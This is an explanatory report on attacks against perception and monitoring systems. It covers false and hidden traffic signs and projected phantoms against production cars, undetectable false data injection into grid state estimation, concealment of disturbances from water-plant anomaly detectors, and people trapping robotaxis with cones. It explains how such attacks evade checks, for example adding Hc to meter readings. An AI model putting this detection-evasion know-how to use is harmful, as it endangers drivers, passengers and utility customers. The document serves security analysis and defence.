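Earlier studies usually reported the share of pictures in which an attack fooled the network, averaged over the car's approach to the sign. Wang and colleagues show why this average can mislead. An attack that always works in one half of the approach and never in the other has an average success rate of 50%. But because the car stores a sign once it detects it, the attack always fails if it is meant to hide a sign and always succeeds if it is meant to show a false one.

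Their new measures divide the approach into memorisation segments. If v is the car's speed and t is the shortest time in which it can store a sign, each segment has length

v × t.

A hiding attack counts as successful only if it works in all the segments, and an appearing attack counts as successful if it works in any of them. If the segments are independent and the attack works in segment j with probability fⱼ, the overall probabilities are

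hiding: f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

appearing: 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₘ),

where m is the number of segments.

Driving faster reduces m, the number of segments in the approach. Suppose a car can read a sign from 60 metres away and needs half a second to store it. The approach contains 12 segments at 36 km/h and six at 72 km/h. An attack that hides the sign in 90% of segments would succeed 28% of the time at the lower speed and 53% at the higher one. A test at walking pace in a car park could therefore make a car look safer against hiding attacks than it is on the road.

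When Wang and colleagues applied their measures to earlier white-box attacks, the success rate dropped from about 56% to about 7%. Hiding attacks that had to transfer to an unfamiliar network succeeded about 13% of the time. The researchers calculated these figures with stand-in networks, so they are not success rates for the four cars. Some improvements in attack design that had seemed to add more than 20% to the success rate added only about 1% once the memory was included. In some cases, a paper's hiding attack appeared easier than its appearing attack under the old measures, but was harder against the whole system.

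Their explanation accounts well for the difference between results on pictures and results on products, but not for why the four cars differed so much from each other. The cars presumably have different networks, cameras and rules for accepting a detection, and outsiders can't examine any of these separately.

### A false speed limit on two production cars

If the analysis is right, false signs should work better against cars on sale than attempts to hide real signs. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, tested this on cars from two leading brands. Two of the researchers also worked on the four-car measurement, so the two studies are not fully independent. Their method, DiffSign, uses an image generator to make a picture that looks to people like a logo or street art but that a network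 recognises as a particular sign.

One of the cars could not recognise stop signs, so the team mostly used a picture that imitated a 5 km/h speed limit. On one car they also tried a "children crossing" sign. They drove past each picture ten times on a sunny afternoon, with the picture either straight ahead or off to the side, while someone in the back seat watched the displays. Between passes they moved the car away and made sure it had cleared its memory, so that one success could not count several times.

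The false sign appeared on the display in 97% of passes. This agrees with the prediction and is a much higher success rate than the hiding attacks had overall. But the newer study changed the attack method and the cars as well as the goal, so the change in goal may not explain the whole difference.

A false sign also has to be detected early enough to affect the car's driving. Ma and colleagues tested DiffSign and three older false stop signs in a simulator, with ten runs for each. The simulated car stopped for DiffSign every time and never for the others. In a road test with a published detector, one of the older signs worked only from about 15 metres, roughly a second away at 50 km/h, while DiffSign worked from 30 metres. A single detection is enough for the car to display the sign, but the car may be too close by then to react.

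At night, a published network recognised the false stop sign in only 47.8% of pictures. Ma and colleagues argue that a commercial system could still accept the sign on every approach because of its memory.

However, people may notice such a picture. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought the DiffSign picture contained a real traffic sign, and 41% thought it was likely to appear in daily life. Most people would therefore find it odd, though a driver has little reason to connect an odd poster with the car's speed limit.

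### Lane markings and projected figures

Two earlier studies made cars respond to things that weren't there, and both measured how the cars moved as well as what their displays showed. In *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), the Chinese security team Tencent Keen Security Lab tested the driver-assistance system of a Tesla Model S. Small stickers on the road made the car steer into the oncoming lane.

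According to Leftlane News' *Researchers use 'small stickers' on road to send Tesla Autopilot off course*, the team first concluded that the lane recognition coped well with broken or partly covered markings, presumably because Tesla had trained it on many damaged lanes. The same sensitivity to faint markings seems to have made it more likely to accept false ones, and three stickers were enough to mislead it. Reducing one kind of error had apparently increased the other, as with the rule about two detections.

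According to the paper's abstract, which Schneier reproduces in *Adversarial Machine Learning against Tesla's Autopilot*, Keen's researchers had full administrator rights on the Autopilot computer and used an improved search method to develop their adversarial examples. A passer-by would not have that access, but the stickers needed no connection to the car, so an attacker could develop them on their own vehicle and use them against another.

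Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) needed no such access for the attacks in *Phantom of the ADAS*. They tested the Mobileye 630, a driver-assistance product that issues warnings, and two hardware versions of Tesla's system in a Model X. A "phantom" is a flat image of an object, projected or shown on a screen, that the system treats as real. The Tesla braked when they projected a pedestrian onto the road. It stopped in the middle of the road when they inserted a stop sign into a digital billboard advertisement for 125 milliseconds. The Mobileye unit displayed false notifications for projected and billboard signs.

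The researchers suggest that Tesla chose to be "better safe than sorry", so the car reacted to whatever the camera detected, even when radar and ultrasonic sensors detected nothing. This would be a reasonable policy for preventing accidents, since ignoring a real pedestrian is far worse than braking for a picture. They insist that phantoms are not bugs, because no programmer made a coding error. The networks had never learned to tell real objects from images of them. Under ISO 21448, this is a functional insufficiency, and the billboard is the triggering condition.

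Nassi and colleagues also built a defence from four small networks, which separately assess an object's light, context, surface and depth. In their tests, it detected 99.4% of phantoms without rejecting any real object. It could still reject real objects on the road, where a fleet encounters vastly more signs than any experiment includes, and each wrongly rejected stop sign could matter.

### How Tesla responded

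Tesla's replies to Keen are the fullest public response by a manufacturer to any of these tests. Keen had also steered the car with a gamepad after breaking into its computer. Tesla treated that as a security vulnerability and said that updates in 2017 and 2018, both before Keen's report, had fixed the main weakness. By contrast, it wrote that the stickers were "not a real-world concern" because a driver can easily override Autopilot with the steering wheel or brakes and should always be ready to do so.

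Tesla also dismissed a third experiment, in which Keen made the automatic wipers start by showing the camera an image on a television in front of the windscreen. The company said that no driver would meet that situation and that the wiper setting was still a test version. This objection is much stronger than its objection about the stickers, because the effect was minor and the set-up would be hard to miss.

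South China Morning Post quotes Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, calling the research "solid work". But InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane* reports that Tesla found the work ineligible for its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities. Experts cited in FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road* also considered the lane attack outside the accepted scope of attacks on autonomous vehicles. If a company doesn't count a weakness as a vulnerability, its processes for finding and fixing vulnerabilities may miss it.

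Whether the driver is an adequate safeguard depends on how quickly the car goes wrong. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work by Sato and colleagues, in which patches on the road surface made automated lane-centring systems leave their lane before even an attentive driver could respond. The driver is a better safeguard against a false speed limit that only appears on a display, since a driver on a motorway will probably ignore a limit of 5 km/h. Driverless cars lack this safeguard.

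Nassi and colleagues sent both companies a series of emails about the phantoms between May and October. Tesla declined to comment on the findings, according to Vumetric's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images* (2020). Wang and colleagues also informed the companies whose cars they tested but kept the names confidential, so owners can't find out whether their own car was among the vulnerable ones.

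### From the display to the road

The two recent studies on production cars recorded what the car displayed, but not whether it braked or accelerated. Many cars with sign recognition leave the response to the driver. Even in more automated systems, a wrong detection may not affect the driving, as Ningfei Wang's team found in 2023 for attacks that hide objects.

Most studies that follow an attack through to the vehicle's movements don't test cars that are on sale. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) used a simulator and found that attacks which wrongly stop a vehicle often worked on several driving systems, while attacks with other goals needed more adaptation to each system. This is consistent with tests on production cars, where triggering a response was easier than suppressing one. *Beyond Crash* (2026) used a small physical model car on indoor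 tracks. A second vehicle carried a screen that displayed changing patterns intended to lead the model car along the attacker's route. The model car had a single front camera and a remote computer, so the experiment is weak evidence about production cars with several sensors.

None of the tests on production cars involved a robotaxi. Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By 'Phantom' Images* notes that both systems in the phantom experiments were Level 2, meaning a human has to supervise them constantly. A robotaxi may be harder to fool, because it can compare a stop sign with a detailed map and with LiDAR data, but it has nobody on board to correct a mistake. These tests can't show which difference matters more.

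The number of trials also limits the conclusions. If an attack fails in all ten passes, its true success rate could still be as high as about 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ten failures would reassure a driver who passes the sign once, but a road authority has to consider all the traffic. Even at a 5% success rate, an altered sign would affect about fifty cars a day on a road that carries a thousand vulnerable ones.

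Each result applies to the software and hardware the car had when it was tested. Keen gained administrator access to Autopilot version 2018.6.1, and Nassi's team tested two hardware versions that Tesla was using by 2020. Later updates may have removed those weaknesses or introduced others. Another laboratory could repeat the Tesla experiments on a current car because the model is public, but to repeat the four-car measurement it would need the researchers or manufacturers to identify the cars.

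## Experiments on monitoring systems in power grids and water plants

Operators of power grids and waterworks can't see most of the equipment they control. They rely on meters that send readings to a control room, usually through a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, which collects and displays them. Meters fail and connections drop, so operators also use software with a model of the plant to check whether the readings are consistent with each other. An attacker who knows the model can try to send false readings that pass this check. This takes more access than putting a sticker on a road sign, because the attacker has to change the readings. Researchers have studied such attacks mostly in simulations and small test plants.

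### False readings that fit the model

Grid operators use state estimation, in which software calculates the most likely condition of the whole grid from its meters. The state, x, is a list of numbers from which the power flows follow, such as the voltage angles at the grid's junctions, which engineers call buses. The readings, z, form a longer list. In the simplified linear version, known as the DC model,

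z = Hx + e,

where e stands for the meters' errors and the matrix H describes how each reading depends on the state. H depends on how the lines are connected and on their electrical properties. The software finds the state x̂ that fits the readings best, then calculates the residual, z − Hx̂, which is the part of the readings that the model can't explain. A residual above a set threshold triggers a bad-data alarm.

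In a false data injection attack, someone adds false values to the readings to make the estimate wrong. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, an extended version of a paper from 2009, proved that the alarm can't detect certain false values. The attacker chooses an error c for the state and adds Hc to the readings. The estimate is a linear function of the readings and recovers the state exactly from perfect ones, so it moves by exactly c:

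new estimate = x̂ + c

new residual = (z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The residual is the same as before, so if the original readings didn't trigger the alarm, the false ones won't either, however large c is.

Suppose a substation has one meter on each of its two incoming power lines, A and B, and a third that measures the total power leaving it. The state consists of the two incoming flows, and the third reading should equal their sum. The table gives the readings in megawatts (MW).

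| Situation | Meter A | Meter B | Total | A + B − total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 31 | 20 | 50 | 1 |
| Attacker adds 12 to meter A | 43 | 20 | 50 | 13 |
| Attacker adds 12 to meter A and to the total | 43 | 20 | 62 | 1 |

In this small grid, the size of the residual is proportional to the mismatch in the last column. An alarm that tolerates a mismatch of 3 MW detects the attack on one meter but not the coordinated attack on two, although both put about the same false reading on line A. In the notation above, c is (12, 0) and Hc is (12, 0, 12).

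### What the attacker must know and control

The attacker needs H, or a good approximation of it. Liu and colleagues note that a grid's configuration changes often because of maintenance and unexpected outages, and that normally only the control centre has the current version. The attacker must also tamper with meters, many of which are in guarded substations, or change their readings before the software uses them.

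The number of meters an attacker must compromise depends on the attacker's goal. Liu and colleagues simulated attacks on standard test grids, the largest of which had 300 buses and 1,122 meters. An attacker who would accept any error and could choose the weakest spot needed only four meters in every grid. Larger grids did not require more because each part of a grid connects to only a few neighbours, so changing one state variable affects only a few readings. An attacker who wanted to introduce a specific error into a specific state variable needed up to 27 meters in the largest grid.

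An attacker who can't choose the meters needs many more. With a random 30% of them, an attacker could construct at least one undetectable attack about 60% of the time in the 300-bus grid and 10% of the time in a 118-bus grid. Success is certain only with more than m − n meters, where m is the number of meters and n the number of state variables. That means any two meters in the three-meter example and at least 823 in the 300-bus grid.

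*Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (2026) cautions that studies of this kind often assume the attacker knows the grid in detail or has access to the detector, which can overstate what an attacker could do. The false readings also have to agree with the ones the attacker can't change. A high evasion rate doesn't by itself show that an attack is effective, since a very small change may escape detection without affecting anything.

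### A test on control-room software

The proof uses the linear DC model, but real grids follow nonlinear equations, and many estimators use them too. Teixeira, Dán and colleagues (2010), in *A Cyber Security Study of a SCADA Energy Management System*, therefore tested the attack on actual control-room software connected to a virtual grid with 14 substations. To falsify the power flow on one line, nominally 260 MW, they calculated false values from a simplified linear model that ignored the grid's current operating state. They wrote these values directly into the software's database.

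When they changed only the reading for that line, the software accepted a 20 MW error but detected and removed errors above 30 MW. When they changed seven readings from five substations together, it accepted a 150 MW error without a bad-data alarm. At 200 MW, the estimator could not find a solution, which an operator would presumably notice.

Contingency analysis, a separate program that calculates what would happen if a line or generator failed, did react. It gave two warnings before the attack, 10 at an error of 100 MW and 27 at 150 MW. The extra warnings might make an operator suspicious, or might lead them to reroute power to solve a problem that doesn't exist. At 50 MW, about a fifth of the line's nominal flow, it still gave only two warnings, so neither program showed any sign of the attack.

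### Protecting a well-chosen set of meters

An operator can make these attacks detectable by protecting only some of the meters. In the three-meter example, protecting only the total isn't enough, because the attacker can add 12 to meter A and subtract 12 from meter B. If the operator also protects meter A, the two protected readings determine both flows, and a large false value on meter B causes a mismatch.

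*Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* shows that, for any grid in the DC model, protecting a set of basic measurements is both necessary and sufficient to detect the attack. Together, these readings are just enough to determine the grid's whole state, so their number equals the number of state variables. For the 300-bus grid, that would be about 300 of the 1,122 meters.

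A utility with less money can concentrate on the most important state variables. *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (2013) looks for the cheapest set of meters that rules out undetectable attacks on chosen variables. *Strategic protection against data injection attacks on power grids* (2011) offers fast methods for selecting meters and placing secure phasor measurement units, which measure voltage angles directly. Adding ordinary meters also helps, but less reliably. Teixeira and colleagues found that it increased the number of readings an attacker had to falsify but did not make the attack impossible.

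All of this depends on what "protected" means. In *Defending Against False Data Injection Attacks on Power System State Estimation*, Deng, Xiao and Lu (2015) criticise most such research for assuming that some meters are absolutely safe. They assume instead that a meter's safety depends on how much the operator spends on it, and look for the cheapest adequate defence. This seems more realistic, because encryption protects a reading from interference on its way to the control room, but not from tampering at the meter.

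### Hiding from a trained detector

The behaviour of a water plant's pumps, valves and tanks is hard to describe with one matrix, so researchers have trained neural networks to recognise normal operation. One common type, an autoencoder, learns to reproduce a plant's normal readings. It reproduces unfamiliar combinations less accurately, so a large difference between its input and output triggers an alarm. This difference has the same role as the residual in a grid, but the model comes from data instead of equations.

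Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, tested how well an attacker could hide a disturbance from such a detector. They used the BATADAL dataset, from a simulated water network with 43 sensors, and data from 82 of the sensors in WADI, a real, small-scale water distribution system in Singapore.

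Their white-box attacker knew the detector's parameters and thresholds and could test false readings on it. Their black-box attacker knew only the general kind of detector the plant used, and couldn't query it because a failed attempt might raise the alarm. Instead, that attacker recorded normal readings and trained a separate network to make abnormal ones look normal. The team also tried replay attacks, which send old readings in place of current ones.

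The table shows recall, the share of readings taken during an attack that the detector flagged.

| What the attacker did | BATADAL | WADI |
|---|---|---|
| Did not hide the disturbance | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Replayed all sensors | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Changed all sensors, white-box | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Changed all sensors, black-box | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Replayed the sensors of one PLC | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Changed the sensors of one PLC, white-box | 0.34 | 0.12 |
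| Changed the sensors of one PLC, black-box | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| As above, but could read only that PLC's sensors | 0.39 | 0.45 |

Replay required no knowledge of the detector and worked best when the attacker controlled every sensor. It was much less reliable when the attacker controlled only some sensors, because their replayed readings didn't match current readings from the rest. In some BATADAL tests, partial replay made the detector flag more readings than if the attacker hadn't tried to hide the attack. The black-box attacker avoided much of this problem. On WADI, with control of all sensors, it reduced the detector's recall to 0.24 using only 16 hours of normal readings.

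Recall per reading can make a detector look worse than it would be in practice. If a detector flags a third of the readings during an attack that lasts many hours, operators may still receive dozens of alarms. But the average can also hide attacks that the detector misses entirely, because it flags others almost continuously.

A live test on WADI gives some evidence about whole attacks. The team disturbed the plant in five ways, and the detector caught four. When they added either kind of concealment, the detector caught none. But they simulated the changes to the sensor values and assumed the attacker controlled all the readings, so the test showed that the calculation was fast enough but not that an intruder could gain that control.

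Robust training helps camera networks to some extent, but it doesn't transfer easily to these detectors because, as Erba and colleagues point out, the detectors learn only from normal operation. The researchers say that authenticating all sensor signals would stop the attack at the process level but would hinder normal operation. Many industrial devices are decades old and can't authenticate their signals.

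### What newer tests have changed

Research on trained detectors still relies heavily on a few test beds. The best known is Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a working purification plant in Singapore that treats about 19 litres a minute in six stages. According to *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026), SWaT's 2015 dataset contains 41 staged attacks. The dataset also includes network traffic, which may reveal an intruder who has made the process readings look normal. Other attacks may be visible only in the readings.

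Attacks are far more common in test-bed data than in real plants. *SRLR* (2025) reports that about 12% of the points in SWaT's test data are attacked. If a detector flagged 68% of attacked readings and 1% of normal ones, about 90% of its alarms would be correct on data like SWaT's, but fewer than 1% would be correct in a plant under attack for one hour a year.

*SRLR* also compares detectors for a system that keeps a power grid's frequency stable. When the attack came from a malicious controller, the detectors' F1 scores, which combine the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, ranged from 0.27 to 0.99. The lowest-scoring detector caught every attack, but about five in six of its alarms were false. An operator might trust some of these trained detectors but would soon switch off others.

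*Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) made the comparison more realistic by fixing the false-alarm rate in advance. Blakely, a researcher at Argonne National Laboratory, tested 11 detectors on a simulated chemical plant and on recordings from a real test facility that uses liquid sodium. He allowed one false alarm per thousand readings, or about three a day. The disturbances came from a systems-theoretic analysis of the test facility, the approach behind STPA-Sec. He applied them to the recordings at four levels of severity.

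The table shows some results at the second level, where the altered values stay within the plant's permitted range but are often far from normal operation. "Classical" means older statistical methods, and "neural" means an autoencoder and a forecasting network. Each figure is the share of altered readings that the best detector of that type flagged.

| Disturbance | Real, classical | Real, neural | Simulated, classical | Simulated, neural |
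|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small changes that resemble an operator's | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Related readings moved together | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| Slow sensor drift with dropouts | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Artificial oscillation in flow | 0.06 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| Replay of earlier readings | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The neural detectors did worst on the real facility, and good results in simulation didn't predict good results there. Every type of detector missed replay attacks in both settings. Both processes ran almost entirely at steady state, so an hour of old readings probably looked much like the current hour.

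Moving related readings together resembles adding Hc to a grid's readings, yet a classical detector flagged all of these changes, probably because some classical methods check how far readings are from their usual levels as well as whether they agree with each other. In the three-meter example, such a method could flag 43 MW on a line that normally carries about 30 MW, even though the sums add up.

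Different detectors also miss different faults. One that measured sudden changes could not detect a constant offset, because adding the same amount to every reading leaves the differences between readings unchanged. It also rated a frozen sensor as less anomalous than a healthy one. Detectors that compared levels easily identified the frozen sensor, so a plant gains more from two methods that measure different things than from two similar ones.

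The study doesn't show that classical methods would resist a skilled attacker, because Blakely didn't adapt the disturbances to the detectors. Erba and colleagues designed theirs to escape detection. Blakely expects neural networks to do better in plants that often start up, shut down or change products, where normal behavior is harder to define. He used the same settings for both plants, so an operator who tuned a neural detector to one plant might get better results.

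If several water utilities train a shared detector, one compromised participant could corrupt it for all of them by supplying bad training data. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) addresses this by checking whether each participant's data is physically plausible. As with false readings, an attacker can try to evade the check by preparing data that stays within the physical limits.

### What an intruder gains by hiding

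Almost all these experiments start with an intruder who can already read and change messages inside the plant's network. Teixeira and colleagues admit that someone with that much knowledge and access could probably do more damage in other ways. An intruder who can send commands to pumps or switches doesn't need to mislead the operators first. Hiding is mainly useful for damage that takes time, as with Stuxnet, malware that changed the speed of nuclear centrifuges while sending false readings to their operators.

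False readings in a control room cause harm when operators act on them. Liu and colleagues accept that experienced operators may notice something odd. An operator can phone a substation, send someone to read a gauge, or compare a tank's reported level with the amount of water pumped into it. An intruder on the network can't easily falsify a mechanical gauge. But these checks take time and staff, and an operator needs a reason to begin them.

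The simplest automatic check raises an alarm when a reading leaves its permitted range. In Blakely's tests, it never gave a false alarm, but it missed nearly everything until the disturbances were extreme. Even at the most severe level, it typically flagged only about 11% of the altered readings. It covered only sensors, so it could not detect changes to the commands sent to valves and pumps.

Even a correct alarm may not lead anyone to look for an intruder. *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS* (2020) notes that most trained detectors can't tell an attack from a fault, and its interviews with 19 researchers and plant engineers found that people respond to the two very differently. The distinction may not matter in the first minutes, because a pump that is about to overfill a tank should stop in either case, but it matters a great deal afterwards. A technician who mistakes an attack for a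 fault and replaces a healthy sensor leaves the intruder in the network.

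## Deliberate interference with robotaxis and navigation in the field

Police and reporters have documented attacks on robotaxis that are much simpler than the ones researchers test, such as specially designed stickers or laser light. The attackers mostly used traffic cones, their own cars and their own bodies.

### About thirty stops in Denver

Waymo opened its driverless service in Denver in September 2026, and the attacks began the same month. A man in a silver Toyota Corolla would stop in front of a Waymo, take orange cones from his trunk, put them around the vehicle and throw eggs at it. According to the police report quoted in Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026), he placed the cones "to prevent the Waymo vehicle from moving". Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos* adds that he sometimes drove off and left the cars boxed in.

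Headlines report 30 or more attacks. The figure comes from a Waymo investigator, who told a detective that the company had "approximately 30 recorded incidents" involving the same suspect. Waymo reported seven of them to the police and sought charges. Tangermann (2026) writes in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* that the man struck seven times in October alone, but these are probably the same seven cases, since the police filed their report that month.

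The cost is less certain. Most reports put the total cleaning cost at about $2,000, or less than $70 per attack. Cuthbertson instead gives $800 to $2,000 per vehicle, which would total $24,000 to $60,000 for 30 attacks. Neither estimate appears to include the fares Waymo lost while the cars were out of service.

Denver's prosecutors declined to file charges. "Because there was no damage, we don't believe that a crime was committed," their spokesman told the Denver Post, and a deputy district attorney called it a civil matter. The office later said it was collecting evidence of possible damage and would work with the city attorney to find a legal way to stop the man. On 3 December, Stumpf reported that officials were still considering whether they could charge him.

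Prosecutors in San Francisco had acted differently in a case with measurable damage. SF District Attorney's *Man Charged in Connection With Multiple Vandalism Incidents of Waymo Vehicles* (2025) announced three counts of vandalism above $400 and one below that amount, which prosecutors could add because the accused had earlier convictions. These charges depend on what an attacker damages. In a TARA, a car immobilized for an hour has suffered operational harm even without physical damage, but that harm is hard to charge as vandalism. Laws against obstructing traffic might fit better.

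The Corolla alone would have blocked the way forward for any car. The cones presumably closed off the ways around it, and a human driver could have got out and moved them. In San Francisco, activists put a single cone on the car's hood, which may work for a different reason. The usual explanation is that the software treats a cone as a road closure, and Tangermann writes that cones obstruct the cameras. Engineers would need to know which explanation is right before they could fix the problem. Software could in principle tell a cone on the hood from a road closure because the cone moves with the car, but a car with a blocked camera should probably stay where it is anyway.

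### Protesters and other drivers

The activists, a group called Safe Street Rebel, announced a "Week of Cone" in July 2023, ahead of a California Public Utilities Commission vote on whether Waymo and its competitor Cruise could expand in San Francisco. Fortune reported that the group said the cars blocked buses and emergency vehicles, added to traffic and carried out surveillance. Stopping the cars demonstrated the weakness, but it also added to the obstruction the group opposed.

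An organiser told KQED, "We don't really need traffic cones to show how vulnerable they are." KQED reported that the city's police and fire departments had by then counted 55 incidents in which self-driving cars got in the way. Waymo and Cruise replied that their cars had driven millions of driverless miles without a human death or life-threatening injury. Both claims can be true, because a car that stops whenever it is unsure will often be in the way even if it rarely hits anyone.

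People had interfered with Waymo's cars in Arizona years earlier. Police in Chandler took reports on three people who threw rocks at the cars in 2017 and 2018, according to Voice Media Group. Police also warned a man who had repeatedly tried to run a Waymo off the road with his Jeep. His wife told the New York Times that he found it entertaining to brake hard in front of the vans. A driver who expects the van to brake in response can do this without knowing how neural networks work.

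### Passengers in a car that won't push through

A blocked car may have a passenger inside. Jeff Hunley was on his way to Denver's Union Station when the man with the eggs attacked his Waymo. Hunley felt safe in the car and doubted that the attacker had noticed him, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times*. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) describes a more dangerous attack, in which vandals in San Francisco left a passenger "helpless and in grave danger".

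Crowds can hold a car in the same way. *Waymos stalled, confused in San Francisco* (Wang, 2025) reports that people surrounded a Waymo shortly before 2 a.m., sat on it and climbed onto its roof. It drove away only after police officers cleared a path. The car was empty and had no visible damage, and the police did not confirm any arrests. In February 2024, according to Cuthbertson, a crowd there surrounded another empty Waymo and threw a firework inside. A locked car protects passengers well from thrown eggs, but it could trap them in a fire.

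A human driver who feels threatened can roll forward slowly and expect people to step aside, but Waymo's cars appear to wait as long as someone stands close in front of them. This protects a child who freezes in the road, a drunk person who won't move, and a police officer with a raised hand. It also lets one person hold the passengers in place by standing there. Although no part of the car has failed, its specification would be insufficient in the terms of ISO 21448 if the designers assumed that anyone standing in front of the car would eventually move.

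An exception for emergencies would require the car to recognise an attack. Suppose the fleet drives 4 million miles a week, someone stands in front of a car once every ten miles, and one in 100,000 of these encounters is an attack. The fleet would then have 400,000 encounters a week, four of them attacks. If the software misclassified only one harmless encounter in a thousand as an attack, cars would start to push towards about 400 innocent people a week. Selika Josiah Talbott, a former federal adviser on autonomous vehicles, warned after the San Francisco incident that such a car "can certainly crush you". The people on the roof would also have been at risk if the car had moved.

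Other remedies don't require the car to drive at anyone, though none would help much in a dense crowd. The car could reverse if the road behind it is clear, or sound an alarm and call the police. It could also leave more room when stopping behind another vehicle so that it can steer out. A remote employee viewing the camera images could judge the situation better than the software, but the passenger would have to wait for that employee to answer.

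Waymo publicly condemned the Denver attacks. Its spokesman called vandalism "unacceptable" and said the company would support officers who decided to take action. Waymo points to its crash record as evidence of its general safety. Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* cites a peer-reviewed study by the company that found a significantly lower crash rate than for human drivers. Company data list more than 1,600 collisions with police reports since 2020. Three were fatal, and the Waymo was not considered at fault in any of those three.

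These figures support the claim that Waymo's cars rarely cause serious crashes. They don't measure how often people trap passengers, because an incident in which the car stands still while a stranger beats on the window doesn't count as a crash. A rule that makes the car wait could improve the crash figures and also make it easier to trap passengers.

### The power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. The outage was accidental, but it showed the public that one condition could stop much of a fleet at once. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, states that more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve the car manually. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services, and one ambulance was delayed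 by 40 minutes.

The official number of stalled cars is hard to reconcile with other reports. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) put Waymo's whole fleet in the city at about 1,000 cars. Either the fleet was larger or the official figure counts some cars more than once. SFist's *Waymo Safety Concerns During Emergencies Being Discussed In SF Hearing* (2026) reports that a lawyer for Waymo declined at a January hearing to say how many cars had stalled because of delays in getting human confirmation, calling the number a trade secret.

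Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) explains that the cars treat an intersection with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop but occasionally request confirmation from a person that it is safe to go. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many cars requested confirmation at about the same time that a backlog built up and some waited in the road.

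CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that Waymo later told the city about 70 people are on duty at any time to help its cars worldwide. If 1,500 cars had each sent one request at once, each employee would have had about 21 to answer. At one minute per request, the last cars would have waited more than 20 minutes, even with no requests from other cities.

Requesting human confirmation at a broken traffic light is a sensible precaution for a single car, because somebody is usually free to answer, but it fails when hundreds of cars send requests at once. Waymo acknowledged that the confirmation requests dated from its early deployment and said it was adapting them to its current size.

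CBS News also reports that the mobile network failed and cut the cars off from the company. Hiring more staff would shorten a backlog but wouldn't help a car that can't reach them. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argued that the cars could have pulled over without a connection, and blamed regulators for requiring one. Software that lets a car leave the intersection on its own would help with both a backlog and a lost connection.

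The city also had trouble reaching the company. At 5:46 p.m., Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive about a car blocking a fire truck on its way to a fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Waymo paused its service at 6 p.m., but the messages suggest nobody told the mayor immediately. At a later hearing, the company took full responsibility for the communication gaps.

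Waymo updated its software after the power cut, but its cars again added to gridlock in San Francisco on 4 July 2026. The mayor then asked California for statewide standards for autonomous vehicles during major events and emergencies, as ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports. The causes may have differed, since holiday crowds don't disable traffic lights as a power cut can, but in both cases many cars faced difficult conditions at the same time.

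A single badly placed car can cause trouble. In another accidental case, a Waymo blocked a street after a shooting in Austin on 1 March 2026, forcing an ambulance to find another route. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that a police officer moved the car within two minutes of arriving, and that officials said the blockage had not significantly hindered the response.

### Whether anyone has tried to stop a fleet

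No attacker is publicly known to have tried to reproduce the December failure. Doing so would require disabling the traffic lights or the mobile network across much of a city, which would do far more harm than the stalled cars. The Denver attacks were much smaller. About 30 stops over roughly two months would hardly have burdened Waymo's remote staff.

The closest thing to a deliberate attack on a fleet came in July 2025, before the power cut. A "cyber-prankster" sent 50 Waymos down a dead-end street, according to Hip-Hop Wired's *Driverless Waymo Vehicle Cruises Through Tense Police Situation In L.A*. The evidence is weak, because the article mentions the incident in one sentence, in a list of mishaps, and doesn't explain how the prankster did it. If people ordered the cars through the app, nobody had to break into anything, and each car did what a customer had asked. Waymo could prevent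 a repeat by limiting how many cars its booking system sends to one street, without changing how the cars drive.

### False positions at sea and in the air

Satellite-navigation spoofing exploits a known sensor weakness and can be done on a large scale. A receiver works out its position from the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites. Because the signals travel at the speed of light, a timing error of one millionth of a second changes a measured distance by 300 metres. The signals are extremely faint when they reach the ground, and the open civilian ones have a published format and traditionally carry no proof of origin. A receiver may therefore accept a stronger false signal and calculate the wrong position. Jamming, a cruder attack, drowns out the real signals and leaves the receiver without a position.

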